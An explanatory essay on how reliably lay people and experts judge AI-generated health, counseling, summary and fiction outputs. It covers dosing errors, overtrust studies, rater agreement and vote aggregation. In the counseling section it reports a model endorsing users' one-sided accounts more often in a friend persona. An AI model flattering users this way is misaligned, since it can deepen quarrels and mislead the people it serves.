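When a patient can't describe his pain, doctors often ask his family. *How well do surrogates assess the pain of seriously ill patients?* (Desbiens and Mueller-Rizner, 2000) compared families' answers with those of hospital patients who could speak for themselves. Families correctly said whether the patient was in pain about three-quarters of the time, but they judged its severity correctly only about half the time. If a chatbot asks a woman to score her husband's pain from 0 to 10 and bases its advice on the number, it relies on the judgment that families are less likely to get right.

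Parents' sense of touch has a similar limit. *The accuracy of mother's touch to detect fever in children* (Teng, Ng and colleagues, 2008) pooled studies that compared mothers' hands with thermometers. Mothers noticed about nine in ten fevers but also felt a fever in about half of the children who had none. At those rates, if 20 of 100 children had a fever, mothers would correctly identify 18 of them and wrongly feel a fever in 40 of the other 80. They would be right in 40 of the 42 cases where they felt no fever, but in only 18 of the 58 where they felt one.

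A parent who types "he's burning up" may be reporting a fever the child doesn't have, and even an excellent chatbot can't correct for that unless it asks for a thermometer reading.

Parents of very sick children seem to trust their own observations. *Parents' experiences and perceptions* reports interviews with 36 parents at a hospital that monitored children's vital signs electronically. The parents felt they knew what to look for and didn't rely on the technology, though they sometimes wanted more information. The interviews don't show how often the parents were right.

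### Doses and sleeping positions

Parents can mismeasure a dose of medicine even when the instructions give the right amount. In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools*, Yin, Parker and colleagues (2016) asked 2,110 parents to measure nine doses of liquid medicine each, using a cup and two syringes. Of these parents, 84% were off by more than 20% at least once, and 21% measured more than twice the correct amount at least once. They made far more mistakes with the cup than with the syringes.

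These mistakes also make parents' reports less useful to AI developers. If a chatbot recommends the correct dose and a father pours half of it, the child's fever may stay up and the father may report that the advice didn't work.

A chatbot can also get the dose itself wrong in a way that is hard to see. The calculation is

volume = weight × dose per kilogram / strength of the liquid.

At 15 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) per kilogram, a toddler who weighs 12 kg needs 180 mg. Children's paracetamol in Britain commonly contains 120 mg in 5 mL, so his dose is 7.5 mL. The usual American liquid contains 160 mg in 5 mL, which makes the dose about 5.6 mL. If a chatbot assumes the British strength and his mother gives him 7.5 mL from an American bottle, he gets 240 mg, a third too much.

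Both volumes look reasonable on a screen. A single 240 mg dose probably wouldn't harm him, so his mother wouldn't discover the mistake, but repeated overdoses over several days can damage the liver. She could catch the mistake by comparing the label with the strength the chatbot assumed, if the chatbot states it and she knows that strengths differ.

Parents' feedback on sleep advice can be misleading. Babies often sleep more soundly on their fronts, so parents who are advised to try this may truthfully report that the whole family slept better. But front sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death. Such deaths are so rare that nearly every family that tried it would see only the benefit. Many doctors recommended front sleeping until around 1990, and a grandmother who followed their advice may vouch for it.

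### Parents who couldn't tell ChatGPT from an expert

Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, tested how parents respond to health advice when they don't know who wrote it. The 116 parents, whose average age was 45, read texts on subjects such as infant sleep training and nutrition. Experts wrote some of the texts, and ChatGPT produced the others under an expert's supervision. The parents rated the texts for morality, trustworthiness, expertise and accuracy, and said how likely they were to rely on them.

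Most ratings hardly differed, but parents rated ChatGPT's texts as more trustworthy and more accurate, and said they would be more likely to rely on them. ChatGPT's texts also changed what parents intended to do about medication, sleep and diet.

Lynch (2024) wrote in the University of Kansas's account of the study, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, that parents trust AI more than health professionals when they don't know who wrote the text. This fairly describes some of the ratings, but it doesn't show that the parents judged badly. An expert had supervised ChatGPT's texts, so they may have been as accurate as the experts' own and easier to read.

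Researchers would have to leave mistakes in the text to learn whether parents can spot them. Leslie-Miller told Lynch that some early versions of ChatGPT's output contained incorrect information. Parents' ratings of those versions would have been more informative, but the researchers would have had to make sure that no parent left the study believing the errors.

Families of intensive care patients also seem to like AI answers for reasons other than accuracy. *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities* compared clinicians' answers with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM. For family satisfaction, DeepSeek's median score was 4 out of 5 and the clinicians' was 3. DeepSeek also did better on completeness and on clarity and empathy, but the two did not differ significantly in medical accuracy or safety. The families' preference was reasonable, because frightened relatives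 benefit from a clear and kind answer, but a developer couldn't use it to tell which answers were medically sound.

### Answers that doctors had graded

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, an early LLM, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four physicians then judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

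In the main experiment of the 2024 preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or GPT-3, without knowing the source. They said whether each answer was valid, how much they trusted it and whether they would follow it.

| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow it (out of 5) |
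|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers trusted GPT-3's low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Comparing GPT-3's high- and low-accuracy answers gives a better idea of how well readers could judge. Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, so a developer who relied on them to flag low-accuracy answers would have missed 87%. They rejected 19% of the doctors' answers, perhaps because these were harder to follow. Readers rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for GPT-3's.

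In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know the cause can't tell that this answer misses the point, and it sounds suitably cautious.

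The study's title overstates its evidence, however. Each physician's verdict was worth three points for yes, two for maybe and one for no, and an answer with nine points or fewer out of 12 counted as low accuracy. An answer that two physicians accepted, one doubted and one rejected would fall into that group. The group therefore contains debatable answers as well as plainly wrong ones, and readers who accepted the debatable ones weren't necessarily mistaken.

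The physicians may also have been too harsh. Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to grade the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower than the doctors'. The two groups were made up of different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. But the original four's grades determined which answers counted as "low accuracy", so some of the apparent overtrust may be those physicians' prejudice against a machine.

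### Choosing from a chatbot's suggestions

Real patients have to describe their problem before they can judge the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both steps with 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

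The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one chatbot (GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta or Command R+ from Cohere). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. In each scenario, participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five actions ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

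The table tracks correct answers from the model to the participant. The control group's figure comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, and the figure for the conversations is an average across the three models.

| Where the researchers looked | Share with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models' answers when given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Models' replies in conversation with participants | about 69% |
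| Final answers of participants with a chatbot | 34.5% at most |
| Final answers of the control group | 47% |

The first drop, of about 26 percentage points, came before participants had any advice to judge. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

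A single detail could change the advice. Two people described the same brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, because patients often don't know which details matter.

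The second drop, of at least 34 points, is more relevant to lay judgment. In at least half of the conversations in which a chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have matched the chatbots' 34.0%, so the participants' own judgment added less than five points.

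The same figures give a rough estimate of how many of the models' suggestions participants kept. In 100 conversations, the models made about 221 suggestions, 75 right and 146 wrong. Participants listed about 133 conditions, 51 right and 82 wrong. If all of these came from the chatbot, participants kept about two-thirds of the right suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones.

Participants had little reason to be selective, because Bean and colleagues asked them to list every condition they considered relevant and didn't penalize wrong answers. By the same rough count, participants still left out about 40% of the AI's suggestions, including about a third of the correct ones.

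They had little information to judge by. Two explained their choices by treating the chatbot like a person, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others found better ways to judge. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested. Another, whose scenario involved pain from a kidney stone, noticed that Llama 3 had got the symptoms wrong and steered it back to a correct conclusion. People can catch this kind of mistake without medical training because they know their own symptoms.

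About 43% of participants' choices about what to do matched the doctors', with no significant difference between those who used a chatbot and those who didn't. Participants tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Judging the chatbot's advice better could have helped only to a limited extent, because the models alone chose the right action in just 56.3% of cases. To exceed that rate, participants would have had to know when to overrule the model.

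People in the GPT-4o group were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing an action, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Nobody had told them how they did, so their recommendations could only reflect how the conversation felt. Developers who collect a thumbs-up at the end of a chat have the same problem.

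### Newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. A better model can solve part of the problem by asking better questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were 28% more accurate on average.

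The researchers checked the diagnoses against those that 517 participants reported receiving from a health professional. The chatbot's list of five possibilities included the reported diagnosis significantly more often than lists by clinicians who read the same conversations. The clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, and participants may have misremembered what they were told. Still, the result suggests that a model can get much of the missing information by interviewing the patient.

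An interview doesn't help the patient choose from the list, though. Breda and colleagues counted a list of five diagnoses as correct if it included the right one. They didn't measure whether users could tell which one was right or made better decisions afterwards.

An AI's explanations help only when the model is right. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an LLM's explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was correct and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors can be misled too.

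If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve lay people's accuracy on average whenever the AI was right in more than p of cases, where

13 × p = 21 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.62.

A model that is right nine times out of ten is well above that, so its explanations would help most patients. But when the model gives a wrong diagnosis, its explanations would make the patient more likely to accept it, and the patient wouldn't know it was wrong.

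People with some medical training can benefit much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed prepared cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with an LLM named the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM were right and none of the others were. Most were in about their eighth semester, so they probably knew enough to describe a case fully and follow the model's reasoning. Because of this training and the prepared cases, the trial doesn't show how well a patient would do with the same model.

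Some consumer health products still seem to have difficulty judging how urgently someone needs care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on written cases. Its advice wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and was too urgent in 64.8% of the cases that people could safely manage at home. Some of these errors may come from how researchers test such tools, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues.

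TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* describes an asthma case in which the tool mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but recommended waiting. A careful reader might notice this inconsistency, but only if she knows that respiratory failure is an emergency.

The tool also tended to give less urgent advice when users played down their symptoms or mentioned family or friends who did. A relative who knows the person well could prevent a mistake. For example, a daughter who knows that her father calls everything "a bit of a twinge" can tell the chatbot that he has never before asked to sit down halfway up the stairs. But a relative who says that he always makes a fuss could make the advice less urgent.

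Some developers have doctors supervise their AI's chats with patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports a study at one hospital in which physicians followed every chat. They never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, but in up to six chats they stepped in to fix or supplement what the AI had written. The study lacked a control group, and Google's parent company funded it. It also can't show whether patients would have noticed the problems themselves, because a physician was there to deal with them.

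Most studies of medical LLMs don't involve real patients. Basu (2026) notes that they usually take place in simulated settings, where the model's output has no consequences. Participants who imagine a headache don't feel the pain, and may ignore a suggestion that would frighten them into calling a doctor if the headache were real.

In a trial in China, participants first guess without help and then use either DeepSeek or a search engine, according to its registry entry, *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. This should help to separate what people already know from what the chatbot adds. The researchers also plan to compare the participants with doctors and with the model alone.

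### Deciding when to ask a professional

Many parents limit what they ask a chatbot. In *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, first-time mothers said they used it for routine questions but preferred professionals when a problem was serious, uncertain or medically complex. Parents of chronically ill children made a similar distinction in *Between Hope and Skepticism*. One mother was happy for AI to remind her of medications or alert her to symptoms, but she wanted a doctor who could "see and understand my child's unique needs" for serious choices.

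This rule is sensible, but a parent has to recognize that a problem is serious before she can follow it, and that takes clinical knowledge. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate urgency with or without a chatbot. A mother who would never let an AI decide about meningitis may still ask it about a meningitis rash because she thinks the rash is routine.

The rule is also hardest to follow when no professional is available. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, a study of families of children with rheumatic diseases, parents saw a chatbot as a quick and accessible option at those times. They might describe a flare-up of their child's illness very precisely, since they have probably seen many, but have little experience of a new drug's side effects.

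People don't often check what a chatbot tells them. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines or health websites. Users may have followed chatbot advice less often because they were cautious, or because many had asked out of curiosity and had nothing to act on. The sample is small, and chatbots have improved and spread since the survey.

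Some patients check one chatbot against another. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), which followed patients over time, one woman consulted two LLMs. Both responses stressed that her problem was serious and recommended an immediate examination with an otoscope, an instrument for looking into the ear, and she promptly sought care. Two models can make the same mistake, as Ana and Ben did about honey, and both of these had only her description to work from, while a clinician with an otoscope could look at her eardrum.

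## How does feedback from lay people differ from feedback from experts?

A company that wants people to compare its diet chatbot's answers can recruit lay raters online fairly easily. Dietitians cost more and are harder to find, so hiring them makes sense only if their labels would differ from lay raters' labels. Researchers can test this by having both groups label the same answers. The results depend on the field and on exactly what the researchers ask.

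### Dietitians, psychologists and an AI judge

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer to each diet prompt, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. Ten lay raters per field also chose, as did GPT-4, acting as an AI judge.

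| Whose choices matched | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| AI judge and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. When the judge was told to act as an expert, its agreement with the experts rose by four points and its agreement with the lay raters fell by four.

The team suspects that LLMs choose like lay people because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences. That is plausible, but the LLM judge and the lay raters may have favored the same qualities for different reasons. The judge often cited an answer's detail to justify its choice, and many people are impressed by detail too.

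The table also doesn't show how often the lay raters and the dietitians agreed with each other, because it compares each group only with the judge. The judge's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that the team compared it with one overall verdict per group on each of the 25 prompts. If so, the judge disagreed with the dietitians on nine diet prompts and with the lay raters on five. If those five were all among the nine, the two groups disagreed on only four prompts and agreed on 84%. If none of them were, the groups disagreed on 14 prompts and agreed on 44%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

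On the same reading, the groups differ by four of 25 prompts in dietetics and five of 25 in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance in either field.

The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Two of them concern problems that a lay rater might well miss. One dietitian rejected an answer for someone with diabetes because "it is WAY more important to communicate the dangers of the ketogenic diet". A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

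Other reasons concerned the reader more than the facts. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a long one might make someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry more. The judge tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, and when acting as an expert it agreed with the psychologists about clarity only 40% of the time. That figure is very rough because it is based on about ten questions.

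### What each group asks for

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down their criteria for judging AI answers, which a choice between two answers doesn't reveal. They interviewed five dietitians, five math teachers, and five lay users per field who had seen a dietitian or had help with their studies. Everyone wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three AI answers.

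| Prompt | An expert's criterion | A lay user's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% each for fiber and protein | "Detail every ingredient in this cereal", with all the nutrition facts |
| Eating with Crohn's disease | A daily fluid goal in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds | A "basic definition/impact of having Crohn's disease" |
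| Losing weight | "Should not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting" | "Examples of high protein, low sugar food options" |
| Correcting a math mistake | "It appears you divided when you should have subtracted" | Point out that something is wrong, and ask questions that re-teach it |
| Explaining quadratic equations | Include the standard form, ax² + bx + c | A few sentences of introduction to ease the reader in |

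An answer that accurately listed the ingredients of a very sugary cereal and then recommended the cereal would meet the lay user's criterion but not the dietitian's. The experts also thought more about the long term. One dietitian wanted answers to encourage only changes that people could keep up. Lay users asked whether the food would fit their budget and whether the answer had clear headings or bullet points. These requests matter too, since a diet won't help someone for long if she can't afford it.

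Nobody tested whether the experts' criteria were right. The fluid rule, for example, does not account for diarrhea, a common symptom of Crohn's disease that increases how much a person needs to drink.

The experts wanted much of what the lay users wanted, including clarity, but they also asked for safety and correct content. After reading the answers, dietitians wrote 4.2 criteria each about making them understandable, more than twice as many as the lay users did. They also wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while the lay users wrote none. In math, both groups asked most often for reasoning and justification, with 5.6 criteria each at the start.

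### The proposed workflow

After people read the AI answers, many of the criteria they added described things the answers already did. For example, one answer opened by stating plainly that the cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then made that a requirement. This problem was worse among the five LLMs that wrote criteria for comparison. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both, but the LLMs didn't flag them.

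To keep the answers from shaping the standard, Szymanski and colleagues propose dividing the work into stages:

1. Experts write criteria for facts and safety after reading only the prompt.
2. An LLM, also working only from the prompt, adds basic checks that an answer covers everything the user asked for. It also helps people turn vague wishes into criteria that a rater can apply.
3. Lay users read the answers during ordinary usability testing and add criteria about clarity, layout and tone.
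4. If the budget allows, the experts return to mark errors and omissions in the answers, which takes more thought than quickly ranking them.

It makes sense to consult experts before they see any answers, because a dietitian who has just read three fluent answers may forget to ask for something that all three left out. The main reason to bring in lay users later is cost, as they could also contribute at the start. In nutrition, lay users asked for visual formatting before seeing any answers, whereas the dietitians asked for it only afterwards. A lay user could also mention her budget at the start. The team has not tried the workflow on a real product or tested whether the criteria lead to more reliable scores.

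### Counseling

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister ignored her birthday out of spite. The chatbot can soothe her by saying that this must have hurt, reframe the event by suggesting that her sister may have forgotten, or endorse her account by agreeing that her sister was spiteful. Endorsing her account may feel just as kind, but it could make the quarrel worse.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the difference. GPT-5.6 answered posts from Reddit users who were venting or wanted advice, and 94 lay adults labeled what each answer in a sample did. Two clinically trained raters labeled 60 of the same answers. The table uses only the judgments the two raters agreed on.

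| What the answer did | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority saw it when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 41% |
| Reframe | 67% | 20% |
| Endorse | 60% | 14% |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 clear cases of endorsement, which is a serious loss for a developer who wants to find them, but they also raised few false alarms. The gap between the two columns is 45 to 47 points in every row, so the raters could tell endorsement from its absence about as well as they could for soothing. Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters have a blind spot for endorsement, but the raters were just much readier to call an answer soothing. A developer might therefore recover some of the missed cases by asking raters to flag endorsement whenever they suspect it, though this would also produce more false alarms.

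Endorsement was hard for the clinical raters too. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 for endorsement and 0.80 for soothing.

Overall ratings were even less useful for finding the problem. In the full set of about 9,000 answers, GPT-5.6 endorsed users' accounts more often when told to act as a close friend than when told to act as a therapist. The lay raters gave the two kinds of answer nearly the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, since the study didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and users' accounts are sometimes accurate.

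Lay raters tend to be more generous than experts. The three communication experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* gave lower average ratings than crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, on 18 of 21 questions about supportive conversations. Only one question, whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, produced what the researchers counted as high agreement between the crowdworkers and the experts. The experts objected that the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different" brushed the other person's feelings aside, while one crowdworker thought it validated them.

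Where the researchers had ratings from the people who had asked for support, the crowd's ratings were closer to them than the experts' were on six of nine questions. The experts were therefore not necessarily a better guide to how those people felt. Some of the match may arise because the crowd and the support seekers shared a habit of giving high scores.

Lay people and experts mostly agreed in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), in which 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to real questions from an online forum. Therapists wrote some of the answers, and ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama wrote the others. Both groups rated the LLMs' answers higher for clarity, support and respect, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

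The researchers had screened every answer for harmful content beforehand, which removed the answers on which a therapist's training would matter most. Both groups also remained wary of LLMs. About three-quarters of the users would rather ask a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice people get in therapy.

### Translation and news summaries

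Differences between lay and expert ratings were a problem for developers before chatbots became popular. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* describes a 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-mark machine translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The professionals' marks ranked the translation systems in a substantially different order, and some automatic metrics matched those marks better than the crowd's scores did. But the professionals identified and classified individual errors, while the crowd gave each translation an overall score, so the change of method may explain part of the difference.

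Experts and lay people showed almost no agreement about the quality of news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings did not exceed 0.08 on any of the four criteria. Differences between the 16 programs that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, so the crowd's ratings would have given a developer almost no help in choosing the best program.

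The crowd's ratings varied with the article, so they weren't random. Perhaps the crowdworkers were partly rating the news story itself. The experts also had an advantage unrelated to expertise, because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second.

### Fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI and human imitations of 50 celebrated authors. The human writers had trained in creative writing at leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs. The expert readers were 28 of these writers, who never read their own work for the study, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. Each reader saw one human excerpt and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which.

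In one version, the LLMs received only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Question | AI version | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
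| Which is better written? | Prompted | about 27% | about 57% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | about 29% | about 51% |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

When the AI was prompted, experts rated the human writing higher in quality, while lay people rated the AI writing higher. When the AI was fine-tuned, both groups preferred its writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal among 28 expert judges, while 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

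The experts probably disliked something that fine-tuning removed. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more likely the software rated an excerpt to be AI-written, the less the MFA-trained readers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. The effect was very weak among general readers.

As with wine, a company that sells to general readers should go by their taste. But their taste is a weak guide here because they barely agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers). The MFA-trained readers had studied at similar programs, so they may have shared a taste that critics elsewhere don't have.

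Lay readers and experts may also look for different things in a story. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modeled the preferences of 101 readers from five earlier studies and found two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story develops its themes and how its emotions shift. But the lay readers and expert critics came from different studies and had read different stories, which may explain some of the contrast.

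### Why AI companies now hire specialists

Leading AI labs have largely stopped relying on low-paid workers for simple labeling, according to Rutgers University's account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol. They now buy examples of complex professional work, particularly in science, law, medicine and academic research. A few large data firms hire experts by the hour and sell their work to the labs.

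Wolfe and Dangol studied posts on X by five of these firms and their chief executives, as well as 29 podcasts the executives appeared on between June and December 2025. The executives sell expert data, so they have a reason to stress how much the laboratories need it. Their statements are good evidence of what the industry offers, but they can't show how many general raters it has replaced or whether the new data contain fewer mistakes.

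The laboratories are also buying mostly demonstrations of how to do the work, rather than preference labels. Home cooking and driving aren't among the fields Rutgers lists, so the shift may do little to improve the feedback on a recipe chatbot.

Developers can struggle to keep experts involved even after finding them. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The teaching experts got tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to design evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. They also worried about putting their knowledge into training data. When the team ran short of examples from the experts, it generated more data to supplement them.

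### Where the groups agree and where they part

Lay people and experts agree most about qualities that readers can see in an answer and want for themselves, such as warmth and a clear explanation. They are more likely to disagree about an answer that omits a warning, recommends an unsafe diet, or sympathetically accepts one side of a quarrel. Such an answer may look good, and judging it requires knowing what it should have included or what might happen to someone who follows it. The two groups also disagree about style, where an expert may notice a cliché that a lay reader enjoys.

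Specialist knowledge can't explain every gap, however. Anyone who reads carefully can check whether a summary is consistent with its article, yet *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports that the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts on consistency was −0.35, where 0 is chance agreement. One LLM judge's agreement with the experts was 0.65. The experts gave mostly high consistency scores, so the crowdworkers' result may be partly due to using the scale differently. They may also have read less carefully.

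Few of these comparisons gave both groups the same pay, time and instructions, so some of the experts' apparent skill may be extra care. This distinction affects whom a developer should hire. Better pay and clearer instructions might get a lay rater to check a summary properly, but she still won't notice that an answer about the ketogenic diet leaves out a danger she has never heard of.

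## Can many lay judges replace an expert?

A company that can't afford to have a dietitian check every answer could show each answer to nine lay raters and use the majority's judgment. Voting removes many mistakes, but whether nine raters can match the dietitian depends largely on whether they make their mistakes on different answers.

### Why votes help

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is

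P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, they reach a correct majority about 90% of the time. Adding judges brings P closer to 100% as long as p is above 50%. Below 50%, voting makes things worse: nine judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 27% of the time.

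The theorem treats every item as equally hard. In practice, judges find some items harder than others, and often share the same reason. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. One judge still averages 70%, but voting helps much less than the theorem predicts.

| Number of judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Right 80% on most items, 30% on the rest |
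|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

In the last column, nine judges get about 98% of the easier items right and 10% of the hard ones. Adding more judges can't improve overall accuracy, because most of them make the same mistake on the hard items. An expert who was right 85% of the time would be more accurate than a crowd of any size.

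A developer can barely tell from the votes which items are hard. On average, 80% of the judges choose the right answer to an easier item, and 70% choose the wrong answer to a hard one, so a vote of seven to two could come from either kind.

### Finding reliable raters without an answer key

A simple majority gives a careless rater the same vote as a careful one. The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do better in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. For dinner plans, their method would work like this:

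1. Take the majority's verdict on each plan as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers to estimate how often she misses a bad plan and how often she flags a sound one. Also estimate how common bad plans are.
3. Recalculate the probability that each plan is bad, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

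Suppose the method estimates that Carla is right 90% of the time and two other raters are right 60% of the time. Carla flags a plan, and the other two pass it. If bad and sound plans are equally common, the odds that this one is bad are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1.

The plan therefore has an 80% chance of being bad, even though Carla lost the vote.

This calculation also assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If eight raters share Ana and Ben's false belief about honey and the ninth is a dietitian, the method starts from the eight raters' verdict. It counts the dietitian's correct warnings as false alarms and may then give her less weight on other plans too.

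### Test questions

A developer can check raters more directly by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. Suppose each question has two options and a rater must get at least eight out of ten right. Someone who picks at random has about a 5% chance of passing. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. So this test excludes most people who click at random but lets through many mediocre raters.

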